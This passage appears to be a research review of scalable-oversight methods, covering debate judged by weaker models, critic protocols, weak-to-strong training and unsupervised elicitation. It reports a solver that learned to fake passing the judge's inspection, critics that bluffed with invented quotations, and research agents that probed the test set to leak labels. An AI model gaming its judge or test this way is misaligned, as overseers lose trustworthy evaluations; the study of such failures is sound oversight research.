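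Kenton and colleagues examined this difference on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the debaters and the judge had the same information. The ninth used images, and debate made no clear difference on it. The table compares a judge that read a debate with the same judge answering alone.

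| Judge | Debaters have an article | Same information for all |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | No gain | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself, so it had no stronger model to learn from. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were closest to an overseer's position, and debate helped them little or not at all unless the debaters had extra information. Even then, every judge did better when it read the article than when it read a debate about it.

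Debate beat a single consultant across these tasks, but a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the strong model argued for the answer it believed. Judges found a lone consultant about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges caught many more of the strong model's mistakes, though they also rejected more of its right answers. This is some evidence of oversight, which a high PGR alone can't provide.

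The transcripts show which of the two conditions failed. Kenton and colleagues studied twelve logic problems that the strongest judge got wrong after a debate. In eleven, the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use that point.

People may be better than weak models at judging debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known technologies, with no hidden text. Debate raised the share of human judges with the right answer from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant brought no improvement. Among language models with no beliefs planted in their prompts, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, most others changed little, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about chance.

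The human result is less impressive than it sounds. The questions had two possible answers, so people started below chance. With roughly 90 judges in that condition, the 57.6% they reached isn't clearly better than guessing. The models mostly started above 70%, so they had fewer errors to correct.

### A critic that is free to agree

When no text is hidden from the judge, the clearest gains come from a less adversarial form of debate. Elasky and colleagues had one strong model, the proposer, write a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, read it and said whether it agreed. Both then made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge that could see the whole problem and solution decided whether the solution was correct.

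They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determine whether a program works, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. Their measure of the judge's performance is macro-F1. For each kind of answer, correct and incorrect,

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60%. Its F1 is 0.75 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375. The measure penalises a judge for approving everything, which is a common fault when a confident author defends a solution.

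The first two columns of numbers show how many problems each model solves alone. The others give the judge's macro-F1, multiplied by 100.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Solution only | With author's defence | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
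| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |

Debate beat the author's unopposed defence by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the last two. Plain accuracy rose less in the first three, by 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 points. Judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions, although Opus 4.5, which had been too strict, changed mostly by accepting more right ones.

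In one programming problem, the critic supplied a fact that the judge hadn't found by itself but could check. The program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and subtree sizes that added up to a requested total. It rejected totals smaller than the number of nodes. When Qwen3.5-35B judged the program without a critic, it traced the sample inputs, found no fault and approved. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for *n* nodes is 2*n* − 1. The judge confirmed this for three nodes (3 + 1 + 1 = 5), then devised a test that neither debater had run, a request for three nodes with a total of 3. It saw that the program would accept this impossible request, and rejected the program.

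In another problem, a critic told the judge, gpt-oss-20B, that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for 0 and approved it with 99% confidence.

### The capability floor

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helps only judges above a certain level of capability. Weaker judges summarise the critic's argument without checking it, and make elementary arithmetic mistakes when they do check. Claude Opus's review of transcripts supports this. When they reached a correct verdict in a debate, the three judges that benefited had checked the solution 91% to 100% of the time, compared with 31% for gpt-oss-20B and 53% for Qwen3-4B. Those two models had checked more often when there was no critic.

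Whether a judge gains from a debate seems to depend on whether it can check a specific claim, not on whether it can solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles but gained as much as any judge, while gpt-oss-20B solved most of the programming problems and gained nothing.

The critic also needs knowledge that the judge lacks. Elasky and colleagues compared how well critics and judges classified the same solutions, and found that critics were clearly better in the three successful pairings but no better in the other two. The minimum ability a judge needs is therefore hard to isolate, because the judges that failed to use their critics also had critics with little to offer. These five pairings can't show how a poor judge would perform with an excellent critic. The Gemma-7B result from Kenton and colleagues is better evidence on that question, because the debaters had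 an article that would have helped Gemma-7B as the judge, but it gained nothing from their debate.

Debate can also help less when the judge is stronger. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model and kept the same debates, the advantage of debate over an unopposed defence shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge did much better without a critic and about as well with one. Simplifying the original judge's instructions also improved its verdicts without a critic, which cut the advantage by about half, to 7.3 points. Part of the original 14.0-point gain therefore came from a prompt that made the judge less accurate when there was no critic.

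The post also reports results on mathematics, which are less clear-cut. With the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 was 53.5 after an unopposed defence and 69.0 after a debate. With the gpt-oss pair, which had failed on code, it rose from 68.2 to 74.6. But gpt-oss-20B scored 75.0 when it saw only the solution, so the author's defence had misled it and the debate only brought its score back to about the same level.

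### Checking the critic or copying it

In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended within three points of the critic's, so nearly all of the critic's advantage passed to the judge. A judge that simply repeated the critic's verdict would get the same result, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit is such rubber-stamping. On code, Qwen3.5-35B's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong.

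A judge that simply copied the critic would score 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong, so this judge did resist many of the critic's mistakes. Critics also tend to be wrong on harder problems, where any judge would do worse. Still, a judge that catches fewer than half of its critic's errors offers limited protection against a deliberately misleading critic.

Judges did as well with only the solution and the critic's first statement as with the full debate, including rebuttals. A second author who defended an independent solution did not help judges as much as a critic did, which suggests that the benefit came from an independent check and not just from more text.

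A commenter on the post objected that this isn't adversarial debate, because a critic that may agree is just part of a more elaborate grading system. That is a fair description, and it limits what we can conclude from the results about untrustworthy models. The same commenter worried that macro-F1 favours judges that approve and reject in more equal numbers. In response, Elasky and colleagues calculated the scores of random guessers with the same approval rates as their judges. On code with the larger Qwen pair, this effect accounted for about one of the 14 points.

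### Training the debaters

All of these experiments used models without training them further. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a strong model through debate and studied the effect on its judge. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some of its outputs and so makes similar ones more likely. When the judge that assigns the rewards is a language model, the model in training can learn to earn higher rewards without getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking.

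The strong model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the fraction of favourable verdicts, so six out of eight gave 0.75. In the debate version, the same strong model also played a critic, which received the remainder, 0.25 in this example.

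Without a critic, the solver soon learned to impersonate the judge, inserting comments that made its solution appear to have passed inspection. Less than a third of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy.

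The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the rewards. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap, or (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6). This PGR is based on the strong model's accuracy after training, so it isn't comparable with the figures for weak models that read messages. More importantly, the judge remained useful while a stronger model was learning to exploit it.

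It did so only under restrictions. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that critics will learn to manipulate the judge unless something restrains them. They used limits of up to 150 words, which also prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. In a separate test, they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic got better at convincing the judge only slowly, even though the model could learn to recognise wrong solutions well.

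### Whether the weakest judges gain most

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself. Its verdicts deteriorated fastest with no critic, more slowly with a critic, and most slowly when the solver could also reply to the critic. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. When it could reply, the solver reached almost the same accuracy with the weakened judge as it did with the normal judge and a critic alone. Preliminary tests with the normal judge found no advantage in adding a reply.

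This result is probably compatible with Elasky and colleagues' finding that the weakest judges gained nothing and that rebuttals never mattered, although the two seem to conflict. The judges were weak in different ways. Qwen3-4B is a small model that often fails to check a claim it is given. The weakened Flash Lite no longer had time to work out its own solution, but it may have kept much of its ability to follow someone else's. In that respect it resembles Gemini 3 Flash, which could rarely solve the puzzles but gained a lot from a critic. If so, debate would help most when a judge can't find the answer but can still follow an argument about it.

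The rebuttals also answered different kinds of criticism. The critics in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues were not trained to win, and they attacked correct solutions in only about 1% to 2% of puzzles and 3% to 11% of programming problems, so the proposer seldom had a false objection to answer. With the weakened judge, the critic learned to bluff during training. It invented quotations from the solution, claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold or capital letters. The solver's reply also used capitals and accusations, but it gave the judge a reason to doubt the critic's claims, and the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had a reply to read.

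Longer debates do not always help a weak judge, since GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse as debates got longer. The tone may also matter. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two strong models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A weak judge may find an agreed solution easier to check than opposing arguments, but if the models agree on something false, neither will point out the error.

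The comparison between the two main studies still rests on an untested assumption about what the weakened Flash Lite could follow. Training debaters against a judge such as Qwen3-4B or Gemma-7B would test that assumption. If the floor on judge ability is real, a rebuttal should only give such a judge another claim it can't check.

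## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues rewarded a solver according to a weak judge's verdicts, so the weak model was in effect training the strong one. Weak-to-strong generalization does this more directly, by training a strong model on a weak model's labels. The two models exchange no messages, and the strong model improves rather than the weak one.

### Three training runs

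Burns and colleagues developed the method at OpenAI in 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had taken about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest (pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). For each pair of a small and a large model, they trained three times:

1. The small model trains on half of a dataset with correct labels. Its test accuracy is the weak score.
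2. The small model labels the other half, and the large model trains on those labels.
3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels, which gives the ceiling.

PGR is the share of the gap between the weak score and the ceiling that the second run closes. It isn't comparable with the PGR of a weak model that reads messages, because here it measures the strong model's performance. The method requires some ground-truth labels for the first run.

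### Language tasks, chess and reward models

Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task, with very different results.

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR with plain training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Whether a statement or answer is right (ethics, common sense, sentiment and so on) | Above 0.2 even with very weak labellers, often above 0.5 for the largest models |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0 with the smallest labellers, sometimes above 0.4 when the two models are close |
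| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot replies people preferred | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

In chess, PGR fell as the strong model grew. Burns and colleagues got better results by having a small model label data for a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for the next. This method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Some large models also solved fewer chess puzzles after training on a much weaker model's labels than they had solved without any training.

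The reward modelling result matters most for oversight. A reward model scores a chatbot's replies, and developers use those scores to train the chatbot, so human judgment usually enters training through the reward model. Burns and colleagues first trained the large model to predict the text of the replies, without any information about which ones people had preferred. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, but most of the gap remained.

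### The confidence loss

Training on weak labels pulls a strong model toward its labeller's mistakes as well as its right answers. To counter this, Burns and colleagues gave the strong model a second target, its own verdict:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(prediction, weak label) + α × CE(prediction, own verdict)

The prediction is the probability that the strong model assigns to "true", and training minimizes the loss. CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty for predictions that don't match the target. The model's own verdict is its prediction rounded to 0 or 1, with the cut-off set so that half the examples in each batch count as true. The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the others.

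Suppose the weak model gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while the strong model gives it 90%. The strong model's probability rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the two loss terms act like a single target of 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training on the weak label alone would pull the strong model toward 0.3 and change its answer, but this target only pulls it from 0.9 toward 0.825.

With the smallest labeller and the largest strong model, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it slightly worsened results for smaller strong models. This makes sense because reinforcing a model's confidence helps only if the model is usually right. The cut-off also assumes that about half the statements are true, which held because Burns and colleagues had balanced the datasets.

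### Why the strong model can beat its labeller

A large pretrained model has usually seen a lot of text about ethics, sentiment or common sense, so the labels mainly have to show which parts of its knowledge the task requires. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt instead of training the model. For the largest models, this often worked about as well as training, which suggests that the knowledge was easy to elicit. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise bases its theory on the assumption that pretraining has already given the strong model the features relevant to the task.

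It also helps if the strong model can't reproduce the weak model's mistakes. Suppose the strong model can't tell four true statements apart, so it has to give them all the same score. The weak model labels them 1, 1, 1 and 0. The score closest to those labels is their average, 0.75. If anything above 0.5 counts as "true", the strong model gets all four right, even though one of the labels was wrong.

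Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved a general version of this in 2024, and *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) builds on the same relation:

strong model's error ≤ weak model's error − misfit

Errors are average squared differences from the truth, and misfit is the average squared difference between the strong model's scores and the weak labels. In the example, the weak model's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.1875. Subtracting the misfit from the weak model's error gives 0.0625, which is exactly the strong model's error (0.25 squared). The proof assumes that there is plenty of data, that the strong model can represent the right answers, and that if it can learn two scoring rules, it can also learn any blend of them.

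The formula also covers cases where the strong model fails to improve on the weak one. If the weak model had labelled all four statements 0, the strong model could have matched the labels perfectly. The misfit would then be zero, and the strong model would repeat all of the weak model's mistakes.

### Mistakes that the strong model copies

How often the two models agree indicates how much the strong model copies the weak model's mistakes. Suppose the weak model is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A strong model that got everything right would agree with it 70 times. If the strong model agrees 85 times, it must share at least 15 of the weak model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found agreement well above the weak model's accuracy, so the strong models were copying some errors. Larger strong models copied fewer, and the confidence loss reduced copying further.

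The strong model also copied the weak model's errors more as training continued. When the gap between the models was large, the strong model's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as a result. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised PGR on language tasks by about 0.15 compared with training to the end, but finding that point required the correct labels.

Burns and colleagues say their results may be too optimistic about people supervising much more capable models, partly because their strong models had no special practice in imitating small language models. Future models will have been trained on enormous amounts of human writing and may predict human mistakes very easily. A model trained on a person's labels could then learn to answer as that person would, including the mistakes.

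The other is leakage from pretraining. The strong models had probably read material much like the test questions, written by people who knew the answers. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues began to test this with image models. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label pictures for a stronger model that had learned only from unlabeled images. The stronger model still became considerably more accurate than AlexNet.

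Because shared mistakes do so much harm, the most accurate labeller isn't always the best one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* cites evidence by Goel and colleagues (2025) that how well the two models complement each other also matters. The paper proves that how often the models agree isn't enough to determine how useful a labeller will be, because either model can be wrong when they disagree.

### Keeping only the labels worth trusting

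Much of the recent progress comes from choosing which weak labels to use. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether the weak model's answer was correct, using the model's internal state as it finished the answer. They then trained the strong model only on the answers predicted most likely to be correct.

In one comparison, OLMo2-1B, a model with one billion weights, labelled multiple-choice questions for OLMo2-13B.

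| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, the labeller | 43.1% |
| OLMo2-13B before training | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B trained on a random selection of weak labels | 74.7% |
| OLMo2-13B trained on the most trusted weak labels | 80.9% |
| OLMo2-13B trained on correct labels | 81.2% |

PGR is 0.83 with random weak labels and 0.99 with trusted ones. But the larger model had already closed most of the gap before training, so a high PGR can mean that training added very little. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring from the untrained strong model. By their measure, random labels recovered 12% of the possible improvement and trusted labels 96%.

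On chess puzzles, training on trusted weak labels sometimes works better than training on correct ones. Qwen3-0.6B solved only 6.9% of the puzzles, but Qwen3-14B reached 44.1% after training on the smaller model's most trusted moves, compared with 39.9% after training on the same number of puzzles with correct moves. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the labels with the correct moves, the score was 43.6%. Nearly all the advantage therefore came from the filter's choice of puzzles, which tended to be easier. Trusted labels worked less well for the OLMo models in chess. OLMo2-13B reached 41.5% with trusted labels and 54.5% with correct ones.

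The filter needs correct labels for some questions, though these can come from a different benchmark with the same format. It worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

### A PGR of 0.97

Burns and colleagues recovered only about a tenth of the gap on reward modelling, but AI agents working largely by themselves have since found training methods that achieve a much higher PGR. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 0.97. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents took five more days and cost about $18,000. The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong one was Qwen3-4B-Base.

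One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, shows how they used what the strong model already knew:

1. Before any training, the strong model says which reply it prefers, with several wordings of the question and both orders of the replies.
2. A statistical model estimates how reliable each weak label is, using signs such as how confident the weak model was and whether the strong model agrees with it.
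3. The program combines each weak label with the strong model's own preference to produce a corrected label.
4. The strong model trains on the corrected labels. The program then uses its new predictions to correct the labels again, and the strong model trains once more.

The 0.97 probably overstates what the method can do. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set partly guided their development. Some agents exploited this by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest.

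Tests on new data are more convincing. The agents' best method also worked for checking solutions to mathematics and programming problems, two tasks the agents hadn't used to develop it. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the strong model's judgments before training were much worse.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences on this data were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they asked for the preferences in the wrong way, since they had the model answer only A or B without reasoning first. The near-perfect recovery on small models hasn't yet carried over to production scale.

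### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

Good results can also disappear when the data changes. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with eight billion weights on labels from models with one to two billion. They then tested the reward models on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness, but with different prompts and different people judging the replies.

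After plain training on a harmlessness dataset, the strong model scored 1.5 points higher than its labeller on that dataset but only 0.5 points higher on another. With a different method, the strong model scored 15.7 points lower than its labeller on the data it had trained on but 10 points higher on one of the other datasets. Le and colleagues got more balanced results by penalising the strong model for moving too far from its original internal representations, although one model still scored 2.6 points lower than its labeller on unfamiliar data.

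They also report PGRs of 15.4 and −13.2. Values like these occur when the labeller and the ceiling are almost equally accurate. Modern small models are often accurate enough on standard datasets to cause this problem, so differences in plain accuracy are more informative than PGR.

### Agents that learn from a weaker agent's failures

Most of these tasks require a single label. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang et al., 2025) extends the method to tasks in which an agent takes many actions in a row, such as searching an online shop for a concealer that suits sensitive skin and costs less than $40.

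1. A weak agent, trained on expert demonstrations, attempts each task several times.
2. A program merges the attempts into a tree. Attempts that begin with the same actions share a trunk and split where their actions differ.
3. In one version, the strong agent learns to prefer the branch that scored higher at each split. In the other, a search through the tree picks out the most promising path, and the strong agent learns to imitate it.

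The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-2-7B was the weak agent and Llama-2-13B the strong one. The ceiling is the score of a strong agent trained to prefer expert demonstrations to its own attempts.

| Agent | Online shopping | Science experiments | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong agent, expert demonstrations only | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
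| Strong agent, preferred branches | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Strong agent, best paths | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| PGR with best paths | 0.88 | 1.08 | 0.89 |

These figures are high, but the weak agent wasn't the only source of supervision. The simulated shop, laboratory and house scored every attempt, so the training data recorded which attempts had succeeded. The weak model's labels in the experiments of Burns and colleagues had no such external check. The result therefore shows that a strong agent can learn from a weaker agent's experience when the attempts are scored reliably.

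The tree made the experience more useful. In the household tasks, Llama-3-8B, the strong agent, scored 59.7 with expert demonstrations alone, 60.4 with preferences between randomly paired attempts, 61.9 with preferences between branches of the tree, and 65.7 with the best paths. Two branches share the same actions until they split, so comparing them shows more clearly which action mattered. A better weak agent also helped. In the online shop, Llama-3-8B scored 63.7 with paths from Llama-2-7B and 65.3 with paths from the better Llama-2-13B.

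### Elicitation without labels

If the strong model already knows the answers, a weak labeller may only get in the way. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, left it out and had the strong model label its own training data. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels that fit together:

score = α × (sum over all examples of the log probability of each label, given all the other labels) − (number of contradictions)

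The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept it understands. The second part rules out contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. Without the second part, the search sometimes gives every example the same label.

The search starts from about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally keeps a worse one to avoid getting stuck. When the search finishes, the model trains on the labels.

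| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on its own labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Guessing an author's gender from blog posts | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

The reference labels are individual people's judgments in the third task and an answer key in the other three. People got only 60% right in the last task, so it was a small case of a model that knew more than its potential supervisors. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also compared the model's own labels with labels that had the same number of random mistakes. The model learned more from its own labels, so the kind of mistake matters as well as the number.

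This method has worked on a production model, unlike the label-correcting method. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant. Overall, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and programming. Another Anthropic reward model assigned these scores, so the comparison depends partly on how well that model scores replies.

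*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for such results. When labels are scarce, many rules can fit them, and most fail on new questions. The paper argues that preferring answers that are coherent according to a pretrained model steers learning toward rules that fit the pretraining data, which are more likely to hold for new questions.

The method can only find concepts that stand out to the model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun. The model could not have known about this preference and did no better than guessing. A worse outcome is that the method finds a different concept from the one people wanted, and without labels they might not notice. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested a range of prompting and probing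 methods on datasets where something other than truth stood out, and all of them performed worse. Many were also overconfident on questions of value that have no settled answer.

### A debate before the labelling

Messages can also improve weak supervision. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model writes comments on the strong model's answers instead of labelling them. The strong model is then trained to answer the way it would after reading the comments, but without being given them.

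In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) sent messages from the strong model (Qwen-14B) to the weak one (Qwen-7B) before training the strong model on the weak model's labels.

1. Two copies of the strong model debate whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. A random draw decides which copy argues for which side, and the debate lasts three turns.
2. Four copies of the weak model train on questions with correct labels. Each copy reads a transcript of a different debate along with each question.
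3. The four weak models label new questions, again with transcripts, and a program averages their predictions.
4. The strong model trains on the averaged labels.

In one debate, the question was what people use to lift large masses of scrap iron, and the proposed answer was electromagnets. The second debater claimed that an electromagnet's field isn't strong enough. The first replied, without further evidence, that electromagnets do lift magnetic materials. A weak model reading this has to rely partly on its own knowledge, but training on correct labels can also teach it which kinds of argument tend to be right.

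The first three tasks in the table ask whether an answer is correct, and the last is about which chatbot reply people preferred.

| Task | Weak model | Strong model, plain weak labels | Strong model, with debate | Ceiling | PGR without debate | PGR with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 0.51 | 0.69 |
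| CosmosQA (common sense) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| AnthropicHH (preferences) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The increases in PGR look large because the gaps are only 2.0 to 3.9 points wide. The debate method raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Lang and colleagues give no margins of error, and on a test of 2,000 questions, chance alone would typically move a score of 92% by about 0.6 points. The preference task is uninformative because even the ceiling is no better than chance. The confidence loss, which had helped a lot with GPT-4, made little difference here. That fits the earlier finding that it works best when the strong model is much stronger than the weak one.

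### What the gain owes to the debate

The method changes two things at once by having the weak models read debates and having four of them label together. To partly separate the effects of these changes, Lang and colleagues trained the strong model on labels from a single weak model that had read one debate and, separately, on labels from four weak models that had all read the same debate and differed only in the randomness of their training.

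| Labels from | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak model, no debate | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| One weak model, one debate | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| Four weak models, same debate | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| Four weak models, different debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% |

Reading a single debate added 0.2 points on each task. Using four models that all read the same debate added at most another 0.1. Giving each of the four a different debate added the most, another 0.4 to 0.8 points. About a quarter of the total gain came from reading a debate at all, and most of the rest came from averaging over several debates.

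As with majority voting, the benefit depends on the labellers making different mistakes, and four different transcripts can mislead them in different ways. Other sources of variety might have worked as well, such as four weak models trained on different parts of the data, or four unopposed arguments for each question. Lang and colleagues didn't test an ensemble without debate, so the experiment can't show that the debates contributed anything beyond variety and the small gain from reading a debate.

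They replaced the debate with either a lone consultant that argued for a randomly chosen answer or a strong model that argued against whichever answer the weak model favored. Neither clearly improved on plain weak labels. On these three tasks, the consultant's results were 0.1 to 0.4 points lower than those from one weak model and one debate, so the advantage of having an opponent is small.

Accuracy fell when debates ran beyond three turns, apparently because Qwen-14B handled long transcripts poorly. It rose when a fourth weak model was added and then levelled off through the sixth, though such a sudden step could easily be noise.

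Lang and colleagues don't report how accurate the weak models became after reading the debates. That number would show how much knowledge the debates had passed to the weak models before the strong model was trained on their labels. The experiment measures only whether the strong model benefited from training on labels from models it had helped to inform.

### What each approach assumes

These methods and the exchanges of messages between models need different things, and they improve different models.

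| Approach | Correct answers needed | Weights that change | What the strong model must be like | Model that ends up better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a strong model's messages | Usually none | Usually none | Honest and usually right | Weak, while it has the messages |
| Judged debate | None | None, unless the debaters train | Able to expose its opponent's false claims | Weak, as a judge |
| Training on weak labels | Yes, to train the labeller | Both models' | Familiar with the task, and not inclined to copy the labeller's mistakes | Strong |
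| Elicitation without labels | None for training | Strong model's | Familiar with the concept that people have in mind | Strong |
| Debate before labelling | Yes, to train the labellers | Both models' | As in judged debate and in training on weak labels | Strong |

Someone who can only exchange text with the strong model can't use the last three approaches. For a developer with access to the weights, these approaches have a clear advantage because the improvement stays in the model and requires nothing extra each time it answers.

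A dishonest strong model can mislead a weak one that reads its messages, as GPT-OSS-120B did when Nilayam and colleagues told it to defend wrong answers. When a strong model is trained on a weak model's labels, it writes nothing for the weak model to read, so it can't mislead it this way. But the strong model may learn to give the answer its labeller would give, even when it could give a correct one. Lang and colleagues' method has both risks.

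The last column of the table matters as much for oversight as the accuracy figures do. Training on weak labels can widen the gap between the two models, and it doesn't make the weak model any better at checking the strong model's answers. On questions without an answer key, someone would still have to decide whether the training had brought out what the strong model knows or taught it to imitate the weak model.

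## Training weaker models on debate transcripts

Distillation changes the weaker model's weights, unlike explanations kept in the prompt. A developer gives a strong model (the teacher) a set of questions, collects its answers, usually with the reasoning written out, and trains a weaker model (the student) to produce the same text. The student can then answer new questions without messages from the teacher, so distillation is the natural alternative to message exchange when the developer has access to the student's weights.

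In plain distillation, the teacher writes the same text regardless of what the student gets wrong. A debate before training would let the teacher respond to the student's mistakes.

### A student that debates its teachers

*Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (Zhou, Huang and Liao, 2025) tested training on debate transcripts with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as the student and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro as teachers. The training questions came with an answer key.

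1. All four models answer the question and write out their reasoning.
2. A program checks the answers against the key. Models with a wrong answer reflect on their mistake, and models with a right answer write feedback for them.
3. All four models receive the same new prompt, which contains the question and the previous round's answers, reflections and feedback. They then answer again.
4. The debate ends when the models agree, or after four rounds.

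Each round therefore produces several responses to one prompt, and often some are right and others wrong. Zhou and colleagues arrange these as a "preference tree". The root is the prompt, including what the models wrote in the previous round, and the branches are a correct and an incorrect response. For example, if Mistral makes an algebra mistake in round one and GPT-4o gets the right answer, their responses form a pair. If Mistral reads GPT-4o's feedback and still gets the answer wrong in round two, while Claude gets it right, Mistral's and Claude's responses form a second pair, under a root that includes the feedback.

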